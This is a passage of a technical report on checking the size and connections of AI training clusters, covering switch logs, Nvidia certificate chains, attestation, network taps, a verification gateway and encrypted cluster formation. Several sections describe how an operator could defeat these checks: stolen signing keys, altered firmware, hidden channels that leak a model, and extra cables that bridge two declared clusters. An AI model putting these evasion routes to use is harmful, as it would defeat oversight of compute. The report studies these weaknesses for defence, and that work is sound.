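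Optical links could make a relay attack easier to detect. Light takes about 5 nanoseconds to travel a metre of fibre, and an optical switch has no queues, so the delay on a link depends mainly on its length. Google's software already uses each link's round-trip time when it sets up a job. A round trip of 1,000 nanoseconds would mean that two chips were at most 100 metres of fibre apart. Relaying the exchange to a building 10 kilometres away would add about 100,000 nanoseconds. The timed reply would have to depend on a secret key in the far chip, since otherwise a nearby device could answer on its behalf.

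### One controller for every change

Frequent changes make each statement about the topology go out of date sooner, but central control makes it possible to record all the changes in one place. A technician who unplugs an InfiniBand cable may leave only a port alert. In a TPU pod, changing the connections between racks normally takes a command from the Pod Manager, which has the time of the change, the ports involved and the job that required it.

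The Pod Manager runs on dedicated servers, separate from the job scheduler, and copies its state to standby servers and to external storage. Google would mainly need to retain those records in a fixed format and sign them. A verifier could then replay a month of changes and find the largest group of connected chips at any moment or over any period. A snapshot from an InfiniBand or Ethernet controller doesn't contain that history.

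The operator could also commit to the log without disclosing it. If it sent the verifier a hash of the latest entries every minute, it could not rewrite them later without detection. The verifier would read the entries only during an audit, so the operator would not have to reveal the size and timing of every customer's job in real time.

The operator runs the Pod Manager, and one altered program could falsify the record for all 48 switches. Each switch's processor carries out the port commands, so an operator might also send a command directly to a switch and leave it out of the central log. Signed logs from the switches would be a check on the central log. The verifier would need all 48, because one unreported circuit could join two slices over a TPU v4 link, which carries 50 GB/s (400 Gbit/s) in each direction, four times the speed threshold in the 2023 executive order.

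The advantage of central control also depends on the network's design. *An Information-Geometric Framework for OCS-Reconfigurable Interconnect Topology in Large-Scale AI Clusters* (2026) describes InfiniteHBD, a proposed design that puts the optical switching inside the transceivers, the small modules that convert electrical signals to light. Its designers report that it costs 31% as much as Nvidia's NVL72. Such a cluster would have no set of 48 switches to inspect, and each transceiver might need its own signed log.

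*RingStitch* (2026) uses optical switches to combine leftover parts of several TPU racks into one slice. With this method, a log that identified only whole racks would be too coarse, and the verifier would have to know which chips each fibre served.

### Switches on sale in 2026

Google had made and deployed tens of thousands of Palomar switches by 2022. *Data Center Interconnect Technology* (Xiong, 2026), a Chinese brokerage report that cites estimates by the research firm Cignal AI, says Google's mirror switches dominated the market in 2025. It also says Google is gradually moving from its own designs, built by contractors, to complete switches from suppliers. For a verifier, this would mean a company other than the operator could install the switch's keys.

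The number of suppliers is growing, and Cignal AI now covers 20. Molex offers a switch with up to 544 ports on each side and an operating system based on SONiC. Converge Digest reported that Triple-Stone, a company in Shenzhen, introduced a switch with 512 ports on each side this year. Lumentum demonstrated its R300 switch with modules based on Marvell chips, and Huawei has sold an optical switch for data centers since 2024. Newer designs steer light inside a silicon chip. *Salience Labs Wants To Scale Up AI With Silicon Photonics Optical Switch* (Morgan, 2026) describes one company's plans, and *PsiQuantum turns its photonics know-how into an optical switch* (Downing, 2026) reports on a laboratory prototype with eight ports.

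None of these companies seems to advertise a root of trust in its switch or a signed log of connections. Google's descriptions of Palomar cover monitoring and fault reports in some detail but mention neither feature. Molex uses SONiC, but SONiC on its own doesn't protect a key or a log from the operator.

Both features may come through the Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes shared hardware designs. Converge Digest says the group's subproject on optical circuit switching includes Google, Microsoft, Lumentum and several smaller manufacturers. The subproject plans to use management interfaces from OpenConfig, which also publishes attestz, the attestation service for packet switches. Optical switches could therefore adopt a similar service without a wholly new standard.

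The same group's S.O.L.I.D. security requirements for routers and switches already include a root of trust, a measured startup and firmware measurements that other devices can request over SPDM, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*. It is unclear whether an optical switch counts as a network appliance under these rules. Even if it does, the measurements would cover the switch's firmware but not the positions of its mirrors, so manufacturers would still have to add the port map and the log.

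## One vendor for chips, switches and network cards

About twenty companies supply optical circuit switches, but Nvidia makes most of the other potential witnesses described so far. It sells the GPUs, the NVLink, InfiniBand and Ethernet switches, the network cards, the DPUs and the programs that manage them. If a GPU, a switch and a network card all sign the same map, the verifier may have three signatures from one company. The extra signatures help against an operator who tampers with single devices, but help much less if the fault lies with the manufacturer.

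### How much of a cluster Nvidia supplies

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Nvidia's chips account for over 60% of AI computing capacity, with Google and Amazon supplying much of the rest. Google and Amazon run many of their own chips in their own data centers, where a verifier has even less independent evidence than in a cluster built from Nvidia's products because the manufacturer is also the operator.

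Nvidia also makes the NVLink switches that connect its GPUs. Converge Digest, reporting a January forecast by the research firm Dell'Oro, says NVLink remains prevalent in near-term scale-up designs, though Dell'Oro expects Ethernet to win in the long run.

Competition is stronger in the scale-out network. InfiniBand, which comes almost entirely from Nvidia, had over 80% of the market for AI back-end networks in late 2023, according to Cabling Installation & Maintenance's *Analyst*. Dell'Oro Group's *Ethernet Extends Lead in AI Scale-Out Networks Despite Strong InfiniBand Rebound* (2026) puts Ethernet at about two-thirds of switch sales in AI clusters in the first quarter of this year. InfiniBand sales more than tripled in the same quarter, partly because operators upgraded existing clusters.

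Nvidia sells Ethernet switches too. In the second quarter, Celestica led Ethernet sales for AI clusters, with Nvidia close behind and Arista and Cisco after them, according to Dell'Oro Group. Over 2025 as a whole, Celestica and Nvidia together had half of that market. If Nvidia had about half of their joint share, and nearly all of the third that is not Ethernet, its part of all switch sales for AI clusters would be roughly

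(2/3 × 1/4) + 1/3 = 1/2

IDC's *NVIDIA Becomes #1 in Datacenter Ethernet Switching* (2026) ranks Nvidia first in Ethernet switch revenue across all types of data center in the first quarter, with 21.5% to Arista's 20.7%. IDC attributes the rise to Spectrum-X, which combines Nvidia's switches with its DPUs and cables. When buyers choose this package, Nvidia makes both the server's network card and the switch it connects to.

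Celestica's lead doesn't necessarily help a verifier. Celestica is a contract manufacturer that builds switches for large cloud companies, which often install their own software. IEEE ComSoc (2026) calls such manufacturers the top choice of the largest AI cloud companies. An operator that buys these switches depends less on Nvidia, but it may also control the software that reports the ports.

### Nvidia's certificates

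The certificates for a GB200 switch tray's signing keys all lead to Nvidia's own certificate authority. Nvidia (2026) lists the following keys for the tray's TPM.

| Key | Holder | Who certifies it |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Nvidia's root authority | Itself |
| L2 | Nvidia's authority for TPM identities, at its headquarters | L1 |
| L3 | Authorities at the factories that install the keys | L2 |
| L4 | The TPM in one tray, which signs quotes with it | L3 |
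| Endorsement key | The same TPM, which only decrypts with it | The TPM's manufacturer |

The endorsement key is the only key in the list that a company other than Nvidia certifies. If a thief stole Nvidia's L3 key and used it to certify a fake attestation key, a verifier who relied on the L3 signature would accept the fake. The encrypted test described earlier for OpenConfig would catch it, because the thief could not show that the key was inside a genuine TPM. The thief could still pass that test by buying a genuine TPM of the same make, so the verifier would also need a record, made before the theft, of which TPM went into which tray.

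The tray's other security chips have no such second certificate, and Nvidia (2026) states that it doesn't support alternatives to its own certificates for them.

Nvidia also publishes the reference values for switch tray components and for its networking devices. A verifier who follows the documented procedure therefore gets the device, its certificates and the list of approved firmware from one company.

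### When a second signature adds evidence

Two witnesses are independent if whatever makes one wrong doesn't make the other more likely to be wrong. In the toy cluster, suppose switch A and card 1 both sign the entry for the cable between them. An operator who wants a false entry must then get a false signature from each.

Let d be the chance that the operator can defeat one device on its own, for example through a flaw in that model. Let v be the chance of a failure at the manufacturer that lets the operator falsify all of its devices at once. The chance of a false entry is

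one signature: v + (1 − v) × d

two signatures, same manufacturer: v + (1 − v) × d²

With two unrelated manufacturers, the chance is the product of their one-signature figures. In the table, which uses invented numbers, d is 5% for every device and v is 2% for the second manufacturer. Only the verifier's opinion of Nvidia varies.

| Verifier's estimate of v for Nvidia | One Nvidia signature | Two Nvidia signatures | One from Nvidia, one from another maker |
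|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6.9% | 2.2% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 50.1% | 3.6% |

If a verifier largely trusts Nvidia, a second Nvidia signature cuts the risk to about a third. If the verifier thinks Nvidia is as likely to be untrustworthy as trustworthy, the second signature reduces the risk very little, while a signature from another maker removes most of it. Even a hundred more Nvidia signatures could not bring the risk below v.

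The last column assumes that the second maker's failures are independent of Nvidia's. That assumption would be wrong for two Ethernet switches that run the same code, as described earlier.

A stolen signing key is one way all of a manufacturer's devices could fail as witnesses at once. A thief with one factory authority's key could certify any number of switches that don't exist, then sign for them with a program on a laptop. Nvidia could revoke that authority's certificate and replace the certificates under it. A thief with the root key could certify fake devices of any type the root covers, and Nvidia would have to replace the root.

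Nvidia has lost signing keys before. In early 2022 the hacking group Lapsus$ stole two of its expired certificates for signing software, and criminals used them to make malware look like Nvidia's programs. Those certificates had nothing to do with device identity, and companies normally guard a root key much more closely.

An insider could achieve the same effect without a stolen key by changing the firmware of both the switch and the card before Nvidia signed it. Both could then leave the same cable out of their reports, and every later check would pass. This would be harder than altering one product, because the insider would need access to both. An outside laboratory could guard against it by compiling the source code itself and comparing hashes, if Nvidia gave it the code.

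A government could also order Nvidia to cooperate. One order could cover its GPUs, switches and network cards, and no certificate would show that Nvidia had complied.

Estimates of v should also depend on how much outside testing a company invites. Baker and colleagues noted in 2025 that Nvidia said it had no bug bounty program to pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Security academics told them that hardware companies rarely ask leading research laboratories to attack their products. Taking chips apart would not settle the matter. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* cites a 2026 survey of methods for checking chips during design and manufacture, which found that no single method gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary.

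### What a single vendor makes easier

The neighbour lists on H100 servers are the best current example of a signed topology. They exist because one company designed the GPU, the switch and the program that compares their reports. Two manufacturers would have to agree on how each device identifies the other and on who corrects a mismatch before they could produce such lists.

A single vendor can also use one protocol across its devices. Nvidia's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists its sixth-generation NVLink switch chip, three generations of ConnectX cards, BlueField-3 and the security chips on its trays as supporting SPDM over the same transport protocol, MCTP. Nertney and Gilson's complaint about inconsistent implementations concerned equipment from several suppliers. If Nvidia added a signed list of neighbours to its devices' measurements,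 one change to a verifier's software could cover most of a cluster.

A regulator would also have only one company to persuade. The US government could make signed port lists a condition of export licences, and Nvidia could add them to devices already in use through new firmware, if the hardware allowed it. Getting the same change from Nvidia, Broadcom, Arista, Celestica and the operators who write their own switch software would take far longer.

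For a domestic regulator, Nvidia's independence from the operator may matter more than whether Nvidia's devices are independent of each other. An operator who wants to hide 100 racks has to corrupt Nvidia, which has a great deal to lose. However, large operators are also Nvidia's largest customers, and Nvidia has owned shares in some of them, including the cloud company CoreWeave. A regulator would want rules separating the staff who issue certificates from those who sell chips.

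### China's distrust of Nvidia

The 50% row of the table may be too optimistic for some governments. On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market under US export rules. The regulator asked for an explanation and supporting documents. It cited calls by US lawmakers for location tracking in exported chips, and claims by US experts that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature.

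Nvidia replied that its chips contain no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. The regulator published no technical evidence. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told large Chinese technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia product, the RTX Pro 6000D.

China's antitrust case against Nvidia concerns its 2020 purchase of Mellanox, a maker of InfiniBand switches and network cards, for about $7 billion. China's market regulator approved the purchase on conditions that included not forcing customers to buy the two companies' products together and keeping those products compatible with other companies' equipment. The regulator opened an investigation in December 2024. In September 2025 it announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the antitrust law and those conditions, and said it would investigate further. In November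 2025 the White House said that China had agreed to end its investigations of US semiconductor companies, including antitrust ones.

Both episodes took place during a trade dispute, and China had reasons to put pressure on Nvidia regardless of what it thought of the hardware. The White House's statement suggests that the antitrust case was at least partly a bargaining tool. The episodes are therefore weak evidence that Nvidia's devices contain anything harmful, but better evidence of how a Chinese delegation would respond to a treaty that relied on Nvidia's root key. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the main obstacles to using chips' own security features, especially between the United States and China.

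The backdoor complaint also shows that attestation itself can cause distrust. A GPU that gives a foreign government signed reports about its neighbours is close to the tracking technology that the Chinese regulator objected to. An operator in China would want to know what the device signs, who can request the reports and whether they leave the data centre.

The distrust is mutual, since the United States has restricted Huawei's network equipment on security grounds for years. Whether witnesses count as independent therefore depends partly on who is checking. Clusters that combine AMD's cards with Cisco's switches would reassure a US regulator worried about stolen keys, but they would do little for a Chinese verifier who feared an order from Washington, because both companies are American.

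### Open and Chinese interconnects

An industry group that includes AMD, Google, Microsoft and the Chinese company Alibaba developed UALink as an open alternative to NVLink. Its first specification, from April 2025, allows up to 1,024 accelerators in one group. Both ends of an NVLink cable normally come from Nvidia, but UALink lets the accelerator and the switch come from different companies. If they do, a verifier could compare signatures under two different roots inside a rack, where today it would find only one.

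Nvidia has loosened this arrangement somewhat. NVLink Fusion, announced in May 2025, lets other companies build chips that connect over NVLink. Such a chip could hold its own maker's key and sign a list of the Nvidia switches it reaches.

Ethernet may bring a wider variety of suppliers sooner. DIGITIMES's *全球AI後端乙太網路交換器3Q26銷售額倍增 1.6T出貨破百萬埠* (2026) reports that sales of Ethernet switches for AI back-end networks doubled in the third quarter, and that large-scale deployment of Ethernet has begun in scale-up networks, which used to rely mainly on proprietary connections. According to Dell'Oro, growing clusters and parts shortages are pushing buyers towards several suppliers, and Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and xAI are adopting Ethernet.

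Neither trend produces a signature by itself. The Ultra Ethernet specification doesn't require switches to sign anything about their neighbours. An open standard for the link lets devices from different makers exchange data, but the makers would still have to agree on a signed neighbour list and exchange their root certificates.

Chinese manufacturers offer independence from Nvidia, but Huawei, like Nvidia, makes the accelerators (Ascend), the switches and the connection between them (UnifiedBus). In September 2025 it announced a system of 8,192 accelerators for late 2026 and published a version of the UnifiedBus specification for others to use. It was one of the three leading sellers of Ethernet switches for AI clusters in 2024, and IDC puts its share of the whole Ethernet switch market at 5.8% in early 2026. A US verifier inspecting a Huawei cluster would be in much the same position as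 a Chinese verifier inspecting an Nvidia one.

In theory, each side could accept the other's clusters if every link had a witness from each country. A US data center would then have to install Huawei switches, and a Chinese data center would have to install American ones, in the part of the building that carries the most valuable data. Neither government is likely to agree to that.

### Certificates that customers install

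A verifier can also replace the manufacturer's certificate authority and keep the manufacturer's hardware. An Open Compute Project specification, with contributors from AMD, Nvidia, Google and Broadcom, describes how. A device has a hierarchy of internal keys, and each key certifies the one below it. An outside party with its own root issues a certificate for one of these keys, which the specification calls the anchor point. This certificate replaces the manufacturer's chain above the anchor point, and the keys below it stay the same.

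The spare certificate slots described earlier allow something similar on the ConnectX-8, the ConnectX-9 and BlueField-3. A treaty body could act as the outside party and enrol each card as a technician unpacked it, with inspectors from both countries present. If someone later stole Nvidia's root key and forged a card, the forgery would lack the treaty body's certificate. Two treaty partners could also each enrol the same card in a separate slot, so that neither had to rely on the other's root.

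Enrolment doesn't help against a fault in the card itself. Nvidia's hardware still creates the keys below the anchor point, and Nvidia's early firmware still computes the hashes that go into the card's startup certificates. If the chip contained a hidden function, the treaty body would be certifying a compromised card. In the earlier example, enrolment reduces the part of v that comes from stolen certificate keys, but not the parts that come from altered firmware and government orders.

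Enrolment also doesn't yet cover the whole cluster, because the security chips on Nvidia's GB200 switch trays accept only Nvidia's certificates.

### Network taps

The network taps that Baker and colleagues propose don't depend on the chip manufacturer. Because the taps only observe traffic, operators could add some versions to existing clusters, though the strongest versions need new hardware close to the chips.

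The operator fears that a tap will be used to steal a model or sabotage a training run, while the verifier fears that the operator will tamper with the tap. To address both fears, Baker and colleagues suggest the following measures, which they warn would be challenging.

- Both sides agree on one simple, open design, which they may develop together.
- The operator scans the finished devices, takes a random sample apart and oversees their manufacture.
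- The operator limits how much data the taps can send out, in many cases by keeping them off the internet.
- The verifier uses suppliers it trusts, puts the taps in cases that show signs of opening, and regularly inspects some of them.

The comparison with the declared work would run on a small "trusted cluster". In one arrangement, the verifier supplies and secures the computers while the operator controls what leaves the room, so the verifier learns the result without taking the data away.

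Taps could also test a topology statement. In the toy cluster, a tap on the cable between switches A and B would record traffic between servers 1 and 4 even if both switches signed false reports. An operator therefore could not present the cluster as two separate halves during a joint training run.

A tap can show that a cable carried traffic, but a tap on an idle cable shows only that nobody used the cable during the recording, and traffic on a cable without a tap goes unrecorded. Someone therefore has to inspect the cluster physically to check that every cable has a tap. Encryption between network cards would hide the contents of the traffic, though a tap could still record its volume and, with some methods, the addresses. Baker and colleagues list both the taps and the analysis of tap data as open research problems.

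### A gateway that neither side has to trust

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes a front-end device that needs no jointly trusted processor. The device would sit where the data center connects to the outside world and handle all traffic in and out.

1. A component called the warden replaces the parts of each packet's header that a sender could choose freely, since an operator could hide messages there. It takes the replacement values from random numbers to which both sides contribute.
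2. The warden holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that their timing carries less information.
3. The verifier's processor hashes the contents and sends only the hashes to the verifier.
4. A glass splitter on that fibre gives the operator a copy of the light, so the operator can confirm that nothing except hashes leaves.
5. Other splitters let the verifier check that the operator's components didn't alter the hashes.

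Each side supplies the parts its own protection depends on and monitors the other side's parts through the splitters. A stolen Nvidia key would make no difference because no step uses one.

The operator keeps the original data. The verifier can later pick hashes at random and require the operator to produce the data behind them and reproduce it from declared work in a separate facility. If 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 random picks would have about a 96% chance (1 − 0.999^3200) of including at least one. By the paper's deliberately pessimistic estimate, the operator of a site with 100,000 GPUs would store 1,260 petabytes of data a year. That would need about €22.5 million of hard drives, less than 1% of the data center's cost.

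The gateway records nothing about links inside the building. An operator could join two declared clusters in neighbouring halls with new cables, and the gateway would carry the same traffic as before, so it can't replace a topology statement.

It could, however, help support the claim that nothing else is connected. Switches and cards can support that claim only within their own network. If inspectors had established that every outside cable passed through the gateway, an operator could not secretly average gradients with another site. The gradients would be among the hashed data, and the operator would have to explain them when the verifier picked those hashes.

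The paper estimates that an operator could still hide about 0.1 bits in each word fragment sent to customers. For 200,000 GPUs at full output, this comes to about 40 Mbit/s, enough to leak a 1-terabyte model in under three days. That rate is 2,500 times slower than the 100 Gbit/s in the 2023 executive order. Sending the 100 GB of gradients from the earlier example once would take more than five hours, though compression would shorten this. The hidden channel is therefore a serious theft risk but a poor way to join two training sites. The design also doesn't limit hidden messages into the data center, so both sites would need a gateway.

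Nobody has built the complete device, but the parts exist, and stock exchanges already use similar taps to timestamp trades. A software simulation of the header changes ran at only about 39 Mbit/s, but specialised hardware has done comparable work at 100 Gbit/s. The paper estimates that a small team would need a few months to build a demonstration. It doesn't cover the physical monitoring that would rule out a second fibre, a radio link or signals over the power lines, which may well be the harder part on a site the operator controls.

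## Attesting the fabric compared with attesting every chip

Of the devices that could act as witnesses in an AI cluster, only the GPUs and NVLink switches in an eight-GPU H100 server now sign anything about their neighbours. The others sign their firmware or nothing. The last row of the table adds a GPU that reports only on itself, because attesting every chip is the main alternative to using the network as a witness.

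| Witness | What it can observe | What it signs today | Whom the verifier has to trust | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfiniBand subnet manager | Every switch, card and cable in one subnet | Nothing itself, though newer switches sign their startup software | The operator, who runs the manager, and the devices that report their own GUIDs | Other subnets, and the GPUs behind each card |
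| NVLink switch trays and their controller | Every GPU and link in the NVLink domain | Firmware and startup settings | Nvidia, and the operator, who administers the controller | Links that run through network cards |
| GPUs and NVLink switches in an H100 server | Each other | Firmware and lists of neighbours' identifiers | Nvidia | Which server they are in, and everything outside it |
| Ethernet switches and their controller | The name that each neighbour announces | Startup software, on some models | Whoever runs the controller, and the neighbours | Separate planes, and switches outside the controller |
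| Network card or DPU | Its switch port and, on some cards, the PCIe devices on the server's side | Firmware | The card's maker | NVLink traffic, and other cards in the server |
| Optical circuit switch | Which fibres it joins | Apparently nothing | The operator | The identity of every device |
| GPU on its own | Its own state | Firmware and driver versions | The GPU's maker | All links |

The main attraction of the network witnesses is that a cluster has far fewer switches than GPUs.

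### How many devices would have to sign

Nvidia's Q3400 InfiniBand switch has 144 ports of 800 Gbit/s. Operators commonly arrange such switches in two tiers. Each lower switch uses 72 ports for GPUs and 72 for the upper tier, and each upper switch has one port for every lower switch. The network can therefore have 144 lower switches, which serve 144 × 72 = 10,368 GPUs if each GPU uses one port. Their uplinks fill 72 upper switches, for a total of 216 switches.

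The same GPUs would fill 144 NVL72 racks. Nvidia's *Appendix B*, a parts list for clusters of GB300 racks, gives most of the figures for a smaller system of eight racks.

| Device | 10,368 GPUs with 144-port switches | Nvidia's eight-rack GB300 design |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 10,368 | 576 |
| Back-end network cards | 10,368 | 576 |
| Compute trays | 2,592 | 144 |
| NVLink switch trays, at nine per rack | 1,296 | 72 |
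| Back-end switches | 216 | 44 |

The large network has one back-end switch for every 48 GPUs, but Nvidia's smaller design has one for every 13. The smaller design's Ethernet switches have fewer ports, and Nvidia lists the same 12 switches for one rack as for two, so a small cluster leaves some capacity unused. Very large clusters also have fewer than 48 GPUs per switch because they need a third tier of switches. Nvidia is working with Noetra on a cluster of 27,500 Rubin GPUs, which would need about 955 switches, or one for every 29 GPUs, if it used 144-port switches and one port per GPU. A Rubin GPU has twice the bandwidth of one such port, so the actual switch count would probably be higher.

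How much a verifier saves depends on which devices have to sign.

| Devices that sign | Number for 10,368 GPUs |
|---|---|
| Back-end switches | 216 |
| Back-end switches and NVLink switch trays | 1,512 |
| Back-end switches, NVLink switch trays and network cards | 11,880 |
| GPUs | 10,368 |
| GPUs and network cards | 20,736 |

If the verifier can trust the back-end switches to name their neighbours, it needs about a fiftieth as many signers as it would if it attested every GPU. With the NVLink switch trays included, attesting every GPU still takes almost seven times as many signers as attesting the fabric. But a switch records the name that a card supplies, and an operator can change that name. If every card therefore has to prove its identity to the verifier as well, attesting the fabric takes more signers than attesting every GPU.

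The cards could instead prove their identity to the switches. Each lower switch would check its 72 cards and sign one statement covering all of them, and the verifier would again receive 216 statements. However, all 10,368 cards would still need keys and suitable firmware, and the verifier would have to trust the lower switches to have checked the cards.

The number of messages matters little, since a computer can check 10,000 signatures in seconds, but the number of devices matters for physical inspection. If an inspector needs ten minutes to check the seals on one device, the 216 switches would take 36 hours, and the 10,368 GPUs would take 1,728 hours, or about 43 working weeks.

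Attesting the fabric has a second advantage in a full network like this one. Of the 31,104 ports on the 216 switches, 10,368 connect to network cards and the other 20,736 connect switches to each other. With accurate statements from all the switches, a verifier could account for every port, so an undeclared GPU would have no port to attach to. The GPUs' own reports can't provide this assurance, because a verifier doesn't know how many GPUs failed to report.

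### GPU attestation across a fleet

Nvidia now attests GPUs in large numbers through Fleet Intelligence, a free service for owners and users of its data-center GPUs. A small open-source program on each server sends the GPUs' signed measurements to Nvidia's attestation service, which returns a pass or a fail. The check runs daily or on demand, and customers can view the results on a dashboard or download them in a report. Nvidia drew on its experience of running hundreds of thousands of its own GPUs, so scale doesn't seem to be an obstacle.

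Nvidia's fleet software could leave a regulator unaware of GPUs that an operator hasn't enrolled. Nvidia first announced it as opt-in software that customers install themselves, so an operator with 10,368 GPUs could enrol only 8,000, and all 8,000 could pass attestation every day. The software's agent also collects data about NVLink and the network, but Nvidia describes signatures only for the GPU measurements. Attestation covers the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but not Hopper, which includes the H100.

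Another company's attestation service may still depend on Nvidia. Intel's service, Trust Authority, checks a quote from an Intel processor itself but forwards the GPU's evidence to Nvidia's service and includes Nvidia's answer in its own result. If Nvidia's service is unavailable, Intel's returns an error, and a long delay can cause the verifier's random number to expire. Nvidia's tools also allow a local check, which would suit a treaty body better, although the reference values would still come from Nvidia.

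VentureBeat reports that 84% of respondents to a survey by IDC and the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, had difficulty validating attestations. Only 18% of organisations already used confidential computing in production. Companies usually adopt confidential computing to protect their own data, so a regulator could expect at least as much trouble from operators who gain nothing from the checks.

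Attesting each GPU separately also doesn't show which GPUs work together. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that the protected areas on current chips suit limited tasks on a single GPU, but not attesting a full training run until confidential computing works across a whole cluster. That conclusion is now partly out of date, since Nvidia's Blackwell servers encrypt the links between GPUs and its Vera Rubin rack extends protection to 72 of them. A run on 10,368 GPUs would still span 144 racks, and a verifier would need evidence that they all belonged to the same run.

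One difficulty in combining so many reports is deciding what to do when a few fail. The draft by Kostal and colleagues takes an "all-or-nothing" approach, in which a customer releases secrets only if every component passes. This works for a server with eight GPUs. Suppose, though, that each GPU has a 0.01% chance per day of failing a check for a harmless reason, such as outdated firmware. Across 10,368 GPUs, the chance of at least one failure on a given day would be

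1 − 0.9999^10,368 ≈ 65%

A rule covering every chip in the cluster would have to tolerate some failures, and an operator could hide tampering among them. With 216 switches and the same failure rate, the chance of at least one failure would be about 2%, so a verifier could investigate every failure.

### Fixed sets and adjustable caps

Chips could also refuse to form a cluster above a certain size, which would enforce a limit without giving the verifier a map of the cluster's topology. O'Gara and colleagues describe two designs for this.

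The fixed set is credited to a 2024 proposal by Kulp and colleagues. Under the proposal, each AI chip in a pod is authorised to exchange data at high speed only with the others in the pod, and the pod's connection to everything outside it is severely limited. A hardware root of trust protects the links, and the chips stop working if they detect altered firmware or an additional chip.

Under the adjustable cap, each chip has a cryptographic identity and checks another chip's identity before exchanging data with it. The chip accepts no more than a set number of partners, and a regulator or other trusted body can raise or lower that number. Chips check the number periodically, so lowering it would shrink existing clusters.

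A cap on each chip's partners would not by itself limit the size of the cluster. In a ring, each chip has only two partners, yet 10,368 chips connected this way can average gradients across the whole ring. To limit the cluster, the regulator would have to approve a closed group whose members can exchange data only with one another. O'Gara and colleagues also mention a cap on the total number of interconnected chips, which would limit cluster size directly, but no single chip can count that total from its own connections.

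The fixed set is closed by design, which makes repairs difficult. At the failure rate of a TPU v4 pod, someone would have to authorise a replacement every day or two. O'Gara and colleagues list how to do this securely as an open question. The procedure would have to retire the old chip permanently, because otherwise an operator could report working chips as broken and enlarge the pod with each false repair.

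### Encrypted cluster formation

Both designs need a way to stop a chip from exchanging data with the wrong chips, and encryption is the obvious one. If chips encrypt everything they send, whoever controls the keys decides which chips can work together.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) builds a broader proposal, flexHEG, around this idea. Each accelerator would be in a tamper-proof enclosure with a small second processor, the guarantee processor, that controls the data entering and leaving the accelerator. The design would be open source so that rival governments could examine it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) explains how these devices would form a cluster.

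1. The operator declares which devices may send data to which others.
2. Each guarantee processor finds the devices on this list to which its own accelerator will send data.
3. It obtains their public keys, either from a table stored on the device or from an outside governance system. The outside system would have to approve the request and could limit the time or bandwidth.
4. It creates a random session key for its outgoing data.
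5. It encrypts the session key for each approved recipient and sends it.
6. The recipients decrypt the session key and use it to read the incoming data.

If the operator has to use the outside system in step 3, that system's approvals become a kind of topology statement. They list which devices can read one another's data but not how the devices are cabled, so the list would stay accurate even if the operator moved every cable. An undeclared chip on the same switch would receive data it couldn't read.

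The protocol uses one session key per sender because AI chips often send the same data to many others. An operator who broke open one device could therefore use the keys inside it to read data from every device that sends to it, and to forge messages from those devices. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each sender occasionally sign a summary of its past messages with its private key, which would expose forgeries. Setting up the keys would require about 107 million encryptions in step 5 if all 10,368 GPUs had to exchange data directly with one another, but the central system could reduce that number.

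Attesting every chip may still require trusting some switches. Ordinary switches can forward encrypted data without reading it, but a switch that uses SHARP to add up data from many GPUs has to decrypt the data first. Petrie and Aarne conclude that such switches would have to join the cluster as flexHEG devices. An operator would then have to either give up SHARP or add the switches that use it to the devices the verifier must trust.

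Encryption seems to require little computing power. Petrie and Aarne estimated in 2025 that encrypting an H100's NVLink traffic would take about 75 operations per byte. At 900 GB/s, that is about 3% of the chip's computing power, while encrypting its PCIe traffic would take about 0.5%. Blackwell GPUs already encrypt NVLink traffic, so the main thing missing is control of the keys. A regulator would want a GPU to release keys only for partners on an approved list.

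Using network cards might be quicker. Petrie and Aarne suggest replacing or reprogramming the card, because all data for the scale-out network passes through it and other manufacturers can supply it. Amazon already puts its own cards in NVL72 systems and, according to Petrie and colleagues, has been working on cards that encrypt all traffic between servers. However, Amazon would control the encryption keys, and no network card can control the NVLink traffic inside a rack.

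### Links outside the declared fabric

Both approaches can fail if an operator finds a path that the witnesses don't cover. Any cable that avoids the declared switches is such a path when the evidence comes from switch attestations. But the cable's route doesn't matter when chips encrypt their traffic, because an unapproved chip can't read data from an approved one.

That protection holds only if the chips encrypt every outgoing connection. If they encrypted only NVLink, an operator could pass data over PCIe to the server's processor and from there to other GPUs. O'Gara and colleagues suggest increasing the delay on PCIe to deter this. But GPUs also load training data and save results over PCIe, so the added delay could slow legitimate work.

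Encrypting PCIe wouldn't fully solve the problem either, because a developer must be able to save a copy of its model, and the operator could send that copy to another cluster. A guarantee processor would need a rule to distinguish an ordinary backup from an exchange between two halves of one training run, perhaps based on how often copies leave the chip.

Attesting every chip also leaves a gap for older chips. A new GPU that checks its partners would refuse to work with an undeclared H100, but two undeclared H100s could still exchange data freely. Statements from switches would reveal them if they used a declared network, but neither approach would reveal them on a separate one.

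### Bridging two clusters with a few devices

The bridge that O'Gara and colleagues describe, in which a few compromised devices pass averaged gradients between two clusters, could be very small.

Suppose a rule limits clusters to 6,000 GPUs, and an operator declares two clusters of 5,184 each but trains a single trillion-parameter model across both. At two bytes per parameter, the gradients take up 2 TB. An 800 Gbit/s network card carries 100 GB/s in each direction, so the clusters could exchange the gradients in 20 seconds with one card each, or in 2.5 seconds with eight each.

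If chips encrypt their data and accept only approved partners, the operator has to compromise chips in both clusters. Chips in the first would send the gradients out in readable form, and chips in the second would pass them on as their own. In this example, the operator might tamper with sixteen of the 10,368 chips.

If a verifier relies only on statements from switches, the operator can link the clusters without tampering with anything. It could add a network card to eight servers in each cluster and connect them in pairs across the clusters with eight cables. All 216 declared switches would still sign true statements, so attesting the fabric is clearly weaker in this respect than attesting every chip.

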